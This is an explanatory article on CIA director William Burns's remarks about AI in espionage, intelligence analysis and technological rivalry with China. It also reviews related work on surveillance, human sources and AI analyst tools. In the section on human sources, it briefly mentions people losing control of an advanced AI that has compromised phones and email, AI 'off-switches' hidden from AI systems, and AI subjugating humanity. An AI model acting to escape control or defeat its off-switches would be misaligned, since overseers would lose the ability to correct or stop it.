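# William J. Burns on AI, espionage and intelligence competition

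## Who is William J. Burns, and where has he spoken about AI?

William J. Burns (born 1956) is an American diplomat who directed the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the main foreign intelligence service of the United States, from March 2021 to January 2025. ChatGPT was released in the middle of his term, and between July 2023 and January 2025 he discussed artificial intelligence in a lecture, a magazine essay, a newspaper article, an onstage conversation and a radio interview. All five are mainly about other subjects. He gives AI a few sentences or a few paragraphs, usually after discussing Russia and China and before turning to the state of the CIA, so the passages are hard to understand without knowing his background, his audience and the other points he wanted to make.

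### A diplomat at the CIA

Burns joined the US Foreign Service as a career diplomat in 1982, after studying history at La Salle University and international relations at Oxford. His father, an Army major general, ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1988 and 1989. Burns worked for Secretary of State James Baker as the Cold War ended, and at the end of 1992 he drafted a memo for the incoming Clinton administration on the dangers ahead. In *A World Transformed and the Role of Intelligence* (2023), he recalled warning in the memo that an authoritarian Russia or a hostile China might one day revive the global military threat that had just gone away. He had also flagged climate change and epidemics. His argument as CIA director had three parts: rivalry between major powers, problems that cross borders, and technology. The lines he quotes from the 1992 memo cover the first two but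 don't mention technology.

He served as ambassador to Jordan from 1998 to 2001, then as the State Department's top official for the Middle East, then as ambassador to Russia from 2005 to 2008. While in the Middle East post, he warned colleagues about what an invasion of Iraq would bring, according to the notes to Foreign Affairs' *America in a World of Upheaval*, a podcast interview from April 2026. In 2008 he succeeded R. Nicholas Burns as under secretary of state for political affairs. (The two are easy to confuse, especially since Nicholas Burns later became ambassador to China.) In 2013 William Burns and Jake Sullivan led the secret talks with Iran that opened the way to the nuclear deal. By then he was deputy secretary of state, only the second serving career officer to reach that post, according to Evercore's *William Burns*. He retired from the Foreign Service in 2014 and ran the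 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, until President Biden chose him for the CIA.

Burns was the first career diplomat to lead the CIA. He had spent decades assessing foreign leaders and negotiating with them, but had no background in spying or engineering. As director he still worked as an envoy. He met the Taliban in Kabul in August 2021, warned the Russian leadership against invading Ukraine that November, and later shuttled between the parties to the Gaza ceasefire talks. In his last weeks in office he told NPR (2025), the US public radio network, that he had made 84 trips abroad and covered more than a million miles. This background may explain why he describes intelligence as a business of human contact, and why his remarks on AI deal with what it might do for officers and governments rather than how the systems work.

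After Burns left office, the investment bank Evercore (2025) announced that he would join that June as senior advisor for global affairs, based in Washington. He also sits on the board of Georgetown University's diplomacy institute, according to Georgetown ISD's *Ambassador William J. Burns*. All five of his statements on AI predate the Evercore job, so the bank's clients did not influence them, but the agency he was running at the time certainly did.

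### What the CIA does, and the words it uses

The Washington Times (2023) contrasted Burns's old work in diplomacy with his new work in intelligence. It said diplomats carry out policy, while intelligence officers recruit spies, steal secrets and give the president analysis without political bias. Within intelligence, different people steal the secrets and analyse them.

Collection means stealing secrets. A CIA operations officer abroad looks for someone who knows what a foreign government is hiding, persuades that person to help, and then has to stay in touch, sometimes for years, without the local security service noticing. What the source hands over is human intelligence, or HUMINT, and the methods that keep officer and source out of sight are called tradecraft. The main obstacle to tradecraft today is ubiquitous technical surveillance, the constant recording of people's movements and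 contacts by cameras, phones, biometric checks and commercial data. Secrets also come from signals intelligence, the interception of communications, which is mainly the work of other agencies.

Analysts, who do not recruit anybody, read intercepts and the material officers have collected, compare them with open-source information (anything a person can lawfully obtain, such as news, social media, public records and commercial satellite images), and write down what they think it all means. For example, a stolen map may show where an army has put its tanks, but the analyst has to judge whether the leader who commands the tanks will use them.

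A mission center is a CIA unit that brings together officers from different directorates to work on one region or issue. In-Q-Tel is an investment organisation that the CIA set up in 1999 to gain access to private companies' technology. Intelligence diplomacy means using contacts between intelligence services, friendly or hostile, to support a government's diplomacy. Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, described it as one of the Biden administration's favoured tools and Burns as its most visible practitioner, but added that it was too early to judge how wise it was. A related practice, strategic declassification, means deliberately publishing some of a government's secrets to undercut a rival, as the US and British governments did with intelligence on Russia's plans before the invasion of Ukraine.

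Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and includes the large language models behind chatbots. Red teaming means testing one's own plans or systems by attacking them as an adversary would. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Definitions of AGI vary, and The Washington Times (2025) used a stricter one that covers all cognitive domains. It reported that the CIA, by then under new leadership, was preparing for AGI without knowing when it might arrive.

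### Five statements in eighteen months

Burns gave the 59th Ditchley Annual Lecture on 1 July 2023 at an Oxfordshire country house, a week after the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow. His host was the Ditchley Foundation, a British foreign policy group that promotes transatlantic ties. In the first half of the lecture, Burns says that the post-Cold War era is over and that governments now face strategic competition with China and Russia, "problems without passports" such as climate change and pandemics, and a revolution in technology. In the second half, he describes how the CIA was adapting, from its budget to its medical staff. Two paragraphs of the nine-page text mention AI by name. In the first half, Burns cites the progress of language models since ChatGPT, and in the second he discusses AI as a help to analysts.

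In the lecture, Burns spoke of the most profound transformation of espionage tradecraft since the Cold War to introduce a passage on smart cities and surveillance, and he came to AI only three paragraphs later. Global Government Forum's *'We have to do it faster and better than they do'* (2023) incorrectly reported that he was describing the harnessing of AI.

"Spycraft and Statecraft" appeared in *Foreign Affairs*, the American journal of international relations, on 30 January 2024. Burns (2024) was writing for people who make or study foreign policy, at a time when Congress was arguing over aid to Ukraine. He wrote that cutting off support would be "an own goal of historic proportions". His larger argument is that the CIA must combine traditional human spying with a command of new technology, and give priority to China while coping with Russia and other problems. Whole parts of the essay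 cover Putin, Xi Jinping and the Middle East before a part called "Smarter spies". AI appears in four paragraphs, and in two of those only as an example of technological change.

Much of the essay repeats the lecture, in places word for word, so they are best read as two versions of one statement. But Burns did add to his remarks on AI. At Ditchley, he had talked about what AI can do for analysts "when harnessed properly". Seven months later, he wrote that the agency was developing its own tools, that they were already helping, and that they would not replace human analysts.

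Burns made his next two statements on 7 September 2024, both with Richard Moore, then chief of the British Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6). They published an article in the *Financial Times* and then spoke at the newspaper's weekend festival in London. According to the BBC's *World order 'under threat not seen since Cold War'*, the heads of the CIA and SIS had never before written an article or spoken at a public event together, and the organisers did not announce their names until minutes before they appeared.

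*Intelligence partnership helps the US and UK stay ahead* (Burns and Moore, 2024) is a tribute to the alliance between the two services and a plea for holding firm over Ukraine. Technology is more prominent in it than in the essay, partly because the war had shown what drones, commercial satellites and open-source software could do on a battlefield. Only two sentences are about AI. In them, Burns and Moore wrote that their services were "now using AI, including generative AI", to summarise material, generate ideas and find key information in masses of data, and that they were training AI to red-team their own operations. Of the five statements, this is the most concrete about actual use.

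Roula Khalaf, the editor of the *Financial Times*, led the on-stage conversation, which the CIA (2024) billed as a foreign policy keynote. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, considered the event highly unusual for a profession that seldom says much in public. It identified the main subjects as the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, the threat from China and the partnership between the services. Burns called the international situation "as complicated as I've ever seen". The speakers also discussed AGI, but this drew little attention at the time, and the BBC reported on both the article and the talk without mentioning AI.

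Burns gave his exit interview to Mary Louise Kelly of NPR at CIA headquarters in January 2025, less than two weeks before he left office. The interview was for a general radio audience and covered Putin, Gaza, Iran, the Islamic State group and the return of Donald Trump. AI came up when Kelly asked about Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. Burns's answer moved from the hacking to China and then to technology, and included one sentence on the need to make better use of AI for analysts and operations officers. NPR's *Q&A* (2025), the written highlights of the interview, omits that sentence.

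### The "plastic moment"

One idea about history connects these texts. Burns thinks the international order is fairly rigid most of the time, but a few times a century it softens and governments can reshape it. He calls such a period a "plastic moment". He used the idea in a talk at Rice University in April 2023, which Russia Matters summarised, and later opened the Ditchley lecture with it. The plastic moment of his youth was the end of the Cold War, when the United States had no serious rival. He told the Ditchley audience that he had lived long enough to see another, in a far more crowded and contested world.

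In every version, Burns says the present moment is plastic because of rivalry between major powers, above all with China, and the revolution in technology. The lecture gives equal weight to climate change and other shared problems, but the later texts give them less. At Ditchley, he said that technology is the main arena of the rivalry but also calls for "some basic partnership" on rules. He did not say with whom. In its summary of the lecture, the Ditchley Foundation took him to mean partnership among like-minded countries, but the sentence comes in a passage about how hard it is for rivals to cooperate, so it would also be natural to read it as including China.

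His boldest claim is that the changes now under way in technology are "more profound" than the industrial revolution or the start of the nuclear age. He made it in the lecture and said much the same in the essay. The Foreign Service Journal (2024), the magazine of American diplomats, quoted that passage from the essay. The claim covers much more than AI, since Burns also lists microchips and quantum computing, and at Ditchley he said the trend was nowhere more evident than in biotechnology. He doesn't argue the point at length. His evidence on AI in the lecture is that newer models outscored people on graduate entrance exams and in assessments of how doctors deal with patients, which suggests rapid progress but hardly establishes so large a claim. By the NPR interview he had softened the wording to a revolution "unlike anything we've seen since the Industrial Revolution", which treats the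 two as roughly equal.

### Speaking for an agency

As CIA director, Burns spoke for the administration and his agency as well as himself. He borrowed some of the administration's phrases, including "inflection point", which he credited to Biden at Ditchley. He also had an agency to defend, staff to recruit and technology companies to win over. He was fairly open about this. He told NPR that when trust in public institutions is low, a director should explain as much as he can. At Ditchley he mentioned a CIA video telling Russians how to contact the agency safely, and added that it was "very much open for business".

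Burns could explain only so much, because most of the evidence is secret. When he writes that AI is already helping analysts, he names no system, gives no error rate and describes no case in which the software missed something or made something up. Outsiders can't check the claim, so they have to treat it as testimony from someone who was well placed to know but also had reasons to sound confident. In the joint article, "we" means two services, and the paragraph on AI doesn't show whether the CIA, SIS or both were using generative AI for a given task.

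Since January 2025 he has been freer to give his own opinions, though former officers must still protect classified information. He has kept speaking in public, including with Aaron David Miller at the Carnegie Endowment in *U.S. Leadership in a Challenging World* (Miller and Burns, 2025). He also appeared on the *Foreign Affairs* podcast in April 2026, where the host, Dan Kurtz-Phelan, started from the "plastic moments" passage and they discussed the future of intelligence, among other subjects.

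## How did Burns think AI would change spying and analysis?

Burns expected AI to change how officers and analysts work. He thought it should sort the material, while people would keep the two jobs he cared about most, recruiting sources and judging what their information means. He argued that cameras, facial recognition, biometric records and data mining have made it dangerous for an officer to meet a source, though the CIA can use the same tools against its rivals. But he thought only people could get some secrets, above all the intentions of autocrats who confide in a handful of advisers.

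Burns discussed surveillance and analysis in separate paragraphs in both the lecture and the essay, and never linked them in a single argument. At Ditchley, he described the "most profound transformation" of tradecraft in the passage on surveillance, not in the one on AI. The two subjects overlap, since facial recognition is a form of AI. But in his later paragraph on AI and analysis, Burns made a milder claim, that the technology "creates new opportunities for our analysts".

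### A meeting in a city full of sensors

Suppose a CIA officer spends an hour one evening with a government official in a foreign capital. Street cameras with facial recognition can show that both were in the district at the time. Phone records show which handsets were nearby, and for roughly how long. Biometric checks at the border can link the officer's face or fingerprints to earlier visits, even if the passport then had a different name. Commercial data, such as card payments and taxi bookings, can show whether the trip was unusual for either of them.

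Each of these records proves little on its own, because thousands of other people went through the same district, but combining them reveals far more. For example, cameras might record 5,000 people near the meeting place and another 5,000 near a place the officer visited a month earlier. Few people would appear in both groups. If only 20 do, and only one of them works in a ministry with secrets worth stealing, the security service can investigate that person, even though no camera recorded anyone doing anything suspicious.

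The records also last, so a meeting that nobody noticed can come to light years later, when the service begins to suspect the officer and searches backwards. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) quotes the columnist David Ignatius on this point: "Even when spies weren't caught red-handed, they could be caught." Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA case officer (an officer who recruits and runs sources) who now works at the research organisation RAND, published the article in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's own journal. He argues that the volume of data once protected spies, because nearly all of it is innocuous and security services did not have the staff to go through it. AI can now search it automatically and pick out the people who deserve a closer look. If the search succeeds, the host country may only expel the officer, but the source will at best go to prison.

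Mulligan says the method is limited because no service can investigate every slightly odd act in a city of millions. A service can use it best against people it already suspects. He concludes that an officer's cover will matter more than it used to and that small mistakes will have worse consequences.

Burns answered that data mining and camera networks "can also be made to work for us", but he gave no example. In the CIA (2024) transcript of his conversation with Moore, he added only that technology was helping officers to get through smart cities and cope with "the use of biometric data against our officers". Presumably a service can look for its rivals' officers the same way they look for its own. Mulligan suggests using similar tools to check that sources have the jobs and contacts they claim.

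Both sides may have the same tools, but the host government has better access to data. It owns the cameras, the border records and often the phone network, while a foreign service has to buy or steal what it can. If an officer relies on software to plan, a security service with similar software can also guess the plan, so Mulligan wants officers to add some idiosyncratic judgement of their own. Burns was right that surveillance technology can both help and hinder spies, but for an officer working in a hostile capital it probably still does more harm than good.

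### The uses that Burns and Moore named

In the *Financial Times*, Burns and Moore listed four uses of AI without giving examples. The first, summarisation, means condensing long or numerous documents, such as a month of provincial newspapers in a language the analyst reads slowly. It saves the most time when there is too much to read, which is also when an analyst is least likely to notice omissions or fabrications in the summary.

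"Ideation" means generating ideas. A model might offer ten explanations for a sudden troop movement when the analyst had thought of six. Poor suggestions do little harm here, as long as someone discards them.

A language model can help find key information "in a sea of data" because it can often match meanings, whereas older search software looks for exact words. A question about a missile factory might therefore also turn up messages in which the staff only call it "the plant".

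In red teaming, AI examines the traces left by an intelligence service's own operation, as a hostile security service would. In the example above, it would try to find the face that appears in both crowds before the other side does. Burns and Moore wrote that the purpose was "to ensure we can still stay secret when we need to". They wrote that they were "training" AI for this work but were already using it for the other three tasks. Red teaming is the only one of the four that deals directly with the surveillance problem, so the AI they described as already in use was mostly for handling information.

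On stage, Khalaf asked Moore whether his service built its own models or used ChatGPT. Moore replied that people would worry if it were just using ChatGPT, because outsiders could then see the material, but he didn't say what it used instead. He then gave a fuller example, from counterterrorism. He said the internet holds an "ocean of extremist bilge", which large language models are very good at sifting and distilling. He added that they can also give officers the "vernacular" they need when they approach somebody who may be involved in a terrorist group.

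This doesn't quite fit the rule that AI sorts and people recruit, because a model has helped word the approach, even though the officer still makes it. Mulligan would go further, suggesting that officers use a secure model as a sounding board before they meet a source, as they would a colleague. He cites research in which AI models rival people at persuasion in specific, bounded settings. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a technology and national security think tank, says that "an accountable human must be able to exercise final judgment" before a service recruits someone, gives a source a task or takes a serious risk. That is a narrower role for people than the one Burns described, because AI could play a part in every stage of recruiting except the final decision.

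### Are human sources indispensable?

"There will always be secrets we need a human to collect," Burns said at Ditchley. In the essay, Burns gave a reason. Personalistic autocrats lead both China and Russia and work within "small and insular circles of advisers", which makes their intentions both more important to know and harder to discover. A satellite can photograph an army at a border, and an intercept can catch a general discussing fuel. If the leader has told only four people what the army is for, and told them in a room without phones, the way in is through one of the four or someone they trust. Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, divides the work in much the same way: satellites photograph missiles, interception catches people plotting attacks, and recruited sources reach foreign decision-making. (William Martin is the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst.)

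A small circle of advisers, however, contains few people to recruit, and all of them are closely watched. The leader may also be undecided or lie to his advisers. Burns acknowledged the difficulty, but he established only that the CIA needs such sources and said little about how often it can get them. He also didn't describe a case in which a person supplied what no machine could. He was proud of the warning that American and British intelligence gave before the invasion of Ukraine, but he never said how much of it came from human sources, so outsiders can't use it as evidence for or against his argument.

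Mulligan makes the most careful case on Burns's side, with three arguments. The first is about scarcity. He argues that AI will make technical collection cheap, as has already happened with satellite images. Anyone can now order commercial pictures with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Once every government can collect well by technical means, the advantage goes to whoever has something the others lack. Mulligan compares this to betting on horses. In the 1980s, gamblers with statistical models began to beat experienced judges of horses. Now every serious bettor has a model, the odds already reflect what the models find, and the extra profit comes increasingly from instinct again. He expects that only people will be able to supply some intelligence, such as foreign leaders' intentions, information on computers with no outside connection, and the workings of "off-switches" for AI, which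 their designers would hide from AI systems.

Another argument is that human sources can help eavesdroppers see through disinformation. Suppose a hostile government uses AI to add ten convincing fakes for every real phone call worth intercepting. An eavesdropper can hear every call but can't tell which one in eleven is genuine. A human source may know that a call took place without knowing what the callers said. Neither is much use alone, but together they can recover the real message.

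Mulligan also argues that the old ways of passing information by hand will become more valuable if deepfakes, phishing and perhaps broken encryption make electronic messages hard to trust. He thinks they would be most valuable if people lost control of an advanced AI system that had compromised phones and email.

Mulligan says the three arguments are largely independent, so if one fails the others can stand. But they don't all support the same conclusion. The argument about communication supports old methods of passing messages, which people could use without recruiting any spies. The one about scarcity shows that an additional human report may become more valuable, but Mulligan accepts that the total number of reports could still fall. A popular version of the case, The Cipher Brief's *Why human intelligence matters more in an AI world*, ends with the prediction that the case officer "will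 matter more than ever". Officers might well matter more for each secret they obtain but obtain fewer secrets, because AI has also made their work more dangerous.

The argument about disinformation has a different weakness, because human sources can lie too. Mulligan warns that a source could ask a language model to invent plausible reports, and that frauds no longer need much talent to keep a false story going. He still expects human reporting to hold up better than electronic collection, since an officer can test one person's reliability over time. AI may also help with that testing. He cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do worse in the field.

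He also states two assumptions, that AI doesn't wipe out or subjugate humanity and that people still have access to some information worth stealing. The second could gradually stop being true. If AI systems come to hold more of a government's plans and officials know less about them, there will be fewer useful people to recruit.

The opposing case is partly about whether secrets are worth the risk of getting them. *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that just after the Cold War information was so hard to get that services risked lives for it. Now information is easy to get but hard to make sense of. True secrets still exist but are far rarer, and services may have to accept that they can't hide well and "learn to fight in the light". Burns's claim can survive this argument, since a rare secret can still be the one that matters, such as whether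 a leader has decided to start a war. But the argument does suggest that fewer secrets will justify the danger to a source. On present evidence, Burns's claim holds for a small number of very important questions, and it would be rash to extend it to human spying in general.

### Will AI replace analysts?

Burns wrote in January 2024 that AI "won't replace human analysts". On stage that September, he said it would not replace "our best human analysts". He was speaking off the cuff, so the word "best" may mean nothing, but it makes the claim easier to defend because it limits the claim to the best analysts.

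His account of what AI does for analysts had also changed. At Ditchley, he said it could find patterns "that the human mind can't". In the essay, he wrote only that the CIA's new tools would help analysts digest material "faster and more efficiently". A pattern that no person could have found is much harder to check than a summary, which an analyst can compare with the original. An analyst who accepts such a pattern gives up some of the judgement that Burns wanted humans to keep.

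The best argument for his claim rests on what he called the "so what" question of why the president should care and what the options are. An analyst has to know the reader as well as the subject to answer it, and has to take responsibility for the answer. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, adds that analysis is a social process, in which people weigh competing interpretations, voice dissent and build agreement. Another argument is that AI has advanced fastest where people can check the answers, for instance by running a program or verifying a proof, and nobody can check today whether a forecast of an autocrat's decision next spring is right.

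Pfaff, who teaches at the National Intelligence University, also argues that AI can't think or generate new knowledge, and she points out that language models give the same answer when asked. But a model's description of itself is weak evidence of its abilities. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, which is new knowledge by any ordinary standard.

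The case against Burns's view has grown stronger since he left the CIA. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* reports that AI is already reshaping some intelligence work, such as video analysis, which once took a lot of manual work. This is close to what Burns expected, but in April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, described much wider use of AI. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports him saying that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that the projects included data processing and translation.

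Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) went further than Defense One and said that nobody had been involved in writing the report. It's hard to know how large a step this was because the press accounts don't specify what kind of report AI produced. It could have been a few lines on what one source said or a long assessment of a country's plans.

Ellis also said that AI "coworkers" would be part of all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said, a view similar to Burns's. But he added that it would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Key judgments are an assessment's main conclusions, usually placed at the top, and they may be the only part worth reading for a busy official. Writing a first draft of them is hard to separate from thinking.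 Ellis expects that within a decade the CIA will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" and officers will manage teams of AI agents.

That timetable already looks slow. In late 2026 AI agents, alone or in large teams, often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Much of an analyst's work is searching, translating, comparing and drafting, which seems no harder for an agent than a day of programming, except that the material is secret and the results are difficult to check.

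Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) take the idea further in *Emergent Intelligence*, another article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. They argue that the traditional intelligence cycle, in which officers collect, process, analyse and distribute information in sequence, is too slow for the amount of data now arriving, and that teams of people and AI should do all of this at once. They foresee three phases. At first AI is a tool that automates repetitive tasks, and officers check its output. Then it becomes a collaborator that combines different kinds of data and helps develop hypotheses. Finally it is a "strategic partner" that monitors world events, devises strategies and looks for chances to influence adversaries, while people concentrate on oversight, ethics and the final decision.

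Rachel Grunspan used to direct the CIA's Digital Futures office, and her two co-authors work there, so the article is a good guide to what some people inside the agency want. It is much less useful as evidence that the plan would work, because it reports no trials or error rates and depends on AI becoming much better at combining data. It also doesn't explain how people would keep the final decision in the last phase, when AI detects and exploits opportunities "autonomously" and teams act without referring decisions upwards, leaving people less time to decide as the system gets faster.

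Pfaff has the same worry about analysis. Burns assumed that AI could take over the reading and leave the judgement to people, but Pfaff argues that generative AI affects judgement much earlier, by influencing how an analyst frames a problem and which explanations come to mind. The analyst becomes an "arbiter of synthetic cognition", who approves or rejects the model's text and, when short of time, may approve it uncritically. If many analysts consult similar models, their conclusions may also converge. Junior analysts are most at risk, since they learn judgement by working through problems with more experienced colleagues, and AI may cut that short. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, sees a similar danger in any digital system that rewards speed, and notes that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error.

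Pfaff's remedies include recording what AI contributed to each product, using several models, and auditing cases in which AI misled analysts. These would help, but they take time, and saving time was a major reason for using AI. Burns is probably right that the CIA will keep some human analysts, since even the most ambitious of these plans leave a person in charge. His prediction does not settle how many it will keep, or whether approving AI drafts will give them enough practice to judge those drafts well.

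Analysts could also keep their jobs but lose their readers. According to The Cipher Brief's *Case for analytic tradecraft reform*, the intelligence agencies' share of the information that reaches decision-makers is shrinking rapidly, and dozens of defence companies are testing AI analysis tools in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran that they hope to sell to governments. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without change the intelligence community may become obsolete before it realises it. In his remarks about AI and analysts, Burns takes for granted that the president will keep turning to the CIA first.

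## What did Burns say and do about technological competition with China?

Burns considered China the CIA's main long-term rival and technology the main area of competition. He wanted the United States to depend less on China for critical goods without cutting economic ties. At the CIA he set up one mission center for China and another for technology, and he shifted a good deal of money to work on China. He said more about technological competition with China than about AI itself, and his successors' statements and actions help to test his approach.

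### Rivalry without decoupling

At Ditchley, Burns called Russia's invasion of Ukraine the "most immediate and acute" challenge and treated China as the longer-term one. He thought only China had both the intent to reshape the international order and, increasingly, the economic, military and technological power to do so. He objected to what Xi Jinping was doing with that power, including repression at home and threats to Taiwan, rather than to China's rise itself, for which he gave the Chinese people credit.

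Burns argued that leadership in technology had made the United States rich and militarily strong, and had let it shape the rules and standards that other countries follow. He thought Chinese leaders understood this as well as anyone and were investing heavily because of it.

Unlike the Soviet Union, China is a major trading partner of the United States. Burns said this trade had served both countries well but had left the United States with dangerous dependencies. Covid had shown the risk of relying on one country for medical supplies, and the war in Ukraine had shown the same for energy. He did not want any country to be at the mercy of "a cartel of one" for critical minerals and technologies. He said it would be "foolish" to decouple from an economy like China's, and that the sensible course was to "de-risk and diversify".

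The distinction between de-risking and decoupling is clear enough for minerals. A carmaker that buys all its magnets from China can add a second supplier at a somewhat higher price and keep selling cars in Shanghai. The distinction is less clear for advanced technology, because Burns's approach also included "protecting our technological edge", which in practice means refusing to sell some things. To a Chinese AI company that can't buy the best chips, this looks much like decoupling. China can also refuse to sell. In October 2026 its science ministry proposed export restrictions on 14 technologies in fields such as AI, biotechnology and solar power, according to *CIA前高官直说了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) that relayed a *South China Morning Post* report. Burns gave no test for telling when de-risking has become decoupling.

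### Do the chip controls work?

Since October 2022 the US government has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In September 2024 Roula Khalaf asked Burns whether these export controls were working as well as he would like, or whether China had been very effective at getting round them, including by obtaining Nvidia's best chips. In the CIA transcript he begins, "No. I mean I think what this administration has done in that area", then calls technology the main arena of competition and ends by saying that the policy "has had some impact as well".

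Khalaf had asked two opposite questions at once, so the "No" could mean that the controls were less effective than Burns wanted, or that China had not been very good at evading them. It could also mean nothing. When she asked earlier whether Moore had any capabilities that the CIA lacked, Burns also began with "No. I mean" and went on to talk about how much the two services learn from each other. The only clear claim left is "some impact", which is modest, and he offered no evidence for it. He then turned to the CIA's reorganisation without mentioning Nvidia or smuggling.

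Burns had reasons to be vague. The Commerce Department runs the export controls, so being specific would have meant publicly judging a colleague's policy. Any detail about how many chips had reached China would also have revealed to Beijing what the CIA could detect.

By late 2026 the debate had shifted to rented computing power. Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, so they didn't have to import them. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, also reported in November that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if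 it loses all access to chips abroad. If the sources are right, there was some truth in both halves of Khalaf's question: Chinese companies had found a way round the controls, and they needed it badly because the controls had made good chips hard to get at home.

### Reorganising the agency

Burns announced most of his structural changes to the CIA on 7 October 2021, about seven months into the job, after reviews he had begun that spring. The CIA (2021) said the new China Mission Center would deal with a challenge that "cuts across all of the Agency's mission areas". Without the center, an officer recruiting Chinese officials in Africa and an analyst of Chinese industry in Virginia might answer to different chiefs with different priorities. Merchant's *CIA creates working group on China as threats keep rising* reported that the agency planned weekly director-level meetings to drive its strategy.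 Marco Rubio, then the top Republican on the Senate intelligence committee, welcomed the plan.

Burns often pointed out that the China center was the CIA's only mission center for a single country. This was partly his own doing, because the same reorganisation folded the agency's Iran center into a wider Middle East unit and its Korea unit into one for East Asia and the Pacific, as a senior official explained in the Inquirer's *CIA creating high-level unit to focus on China*. Burns promised to keep a sharp focus on Iran and North Korea.

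The other new unit was the Transnational and Technology Mission Center. It covered AI and other new technologies, but also economic security, climate change and global health issues such as pandemics.

He also created the post of chief technology officer. In April 2022 the CIA (2022) named Nand Mulchandani, who had co-founded several start-ups and had most recently been technology chief and acting director of the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Mulchandani's advice partly made up for Burns's own lack of a technical background. Burns told the London audience that he was "technologically challenged". A fellowship scheme brought outside experts into the agency for a year or two.

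At Ditchley, Burns also mentioned CIA Labs, calling it "another new program". The CIA had launched it in September 2020 (CIA, 2020), six months before he arrived, and he continued it. CIA Labs is an in-house research arm that works with universities, companies and other federal laboratories on subjects including AI and quantum computing. Officers can obtain patents and licences for what they invent there, which may help the agency keep scientists who could earn more elsewhere.

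### How much did the CIA spend on China?

Burns said at Ditchley that "priorities aren't real unless budgets follow them". He gave budget figures on three occasions, but the figures don't all measure the same thing.

| Occasion | What Burns said had grown | By how much | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley lecture, July 2023 | China's share of the CIA budget | More than doubled | Two years |
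| *Foreign Affairs* essay, January 2024 | China's share of the CIA budget | More than doubled | Two years |
| Conversation with Moore, September 2024 | The amount spent on China | Tripled, to about 20 per cent of the total | Three years |

The Washington Times (2024) correctly quoted the essay's sentence about the share of the agency's budget devoted to China, but also reported that the agency had "doubled its budget" to focus on China. That share can double without any change in the total budget.

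The September 2024 figures allow a rough estimate of China's share of the CIA's budget when Burns started in 2021. If the total budget was the same in 2024, the starting share was a third of 20 per cent, or about 6.7 per cent. If the total had grown by a fifth, from 100 units to 120, China's 20 per cent in 2024 was 24 units. A third of that is 8 units, or 8 per cent of the 2021 budget.

Burns's earlier claim that the share more than doubled in two years is consistent with either case. If all the periods began in about 2021, the share would have passed 13 per cent by mid-2023 with a flat budget, or 16 per cent with a growing one, leaving a year for it to reach 20 per cent.

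Outsiders can't check these figures. The government publishes a total for its national intelligence programme but keeps the CIA's part secret. Burns also didn't say what counts as spending on China. He told the Ditchley audience that the China mission "extends today to every part of CIA", and an agency can increase the share of spending on such a broad mission partly by relabelling existing work. An officer in Latin America who has always reported on ports might now count towards China because a Chinese company has bought one. Even if every dollar was new, spending figures don't show whether the CIA recruited better sources in Beijing or understood Xi's plans any better.

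### Working with private companies

Burns thought the CIA could not keep up with China by itself. Moore explained on stage that this was because many key technologies now come from the private sector, whereas in the 1950s they came out of government and defence. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment organisation, was an early response to this change. It invests in young companies whose products might be useful to spies, which lets the agency learn about the technology early and ask for changes. Burns said at Ditchley that the CIA had been an early investor in what became Google Earth. Britain later copied the idea with its National Security Strategic Investment Fund.

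Burns told Khalaf that the CIA had "vastly expanded that" over the previous three and a half years. "That" could mean In-Q-Tel or partnerships with companies in general, and he gave no figures for either. In-Q-Tel's method is also a poor fit for advanced AI. A few million dollars can buy influence over a small mapping company, but the companies that make the most capable AI models are worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and the CIA is one of their many customers.

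There is better evidence on what happened once the CIA had found a technology it wanted to buy, and it suggests the agency was slow. In *Technology at the Agency*, written after the 2021 changes, the CIA said it wanted to be "an early adopter" of technology it had not invented. John Ratcliffe, who succeeded Burns in January 2025, gave a different account in a June 2026 speech to technology companies and officials, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*. According to Ratcliffe (2026), before he took over, buying a new technology for the whole agency had taken up to 24 months, and the security assessment then took at least nine more. The whole process often lasted three years or longer, by which time an AI model would be several generations old.

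Ratcliffe had an incentive to make the CIA he took over from Burns look bad, but he was speaking to many of the companies that had experienced those delays, and he admitted that the agency "hasn't always been the easiest agency to work with". If his figures are roughly right, Burns did more to bring the CIA into contact with companies than to get their products to its officers.

Ratcliffe has concentrated on buying technology. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) announced a new acquisition framework, with a central system for vetting suppliers and a shorter approval process for software. By June, Ratcliffe said, the agency was moving towards completing most purchases within six months and had made nearly 400 in half a year. He also set up an Office of Corporate Partnerships to give companies a single point of contact, and turned the Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission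 Systems focused on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. The number of purchases is not evidence of how many were important or how many officers use the products.

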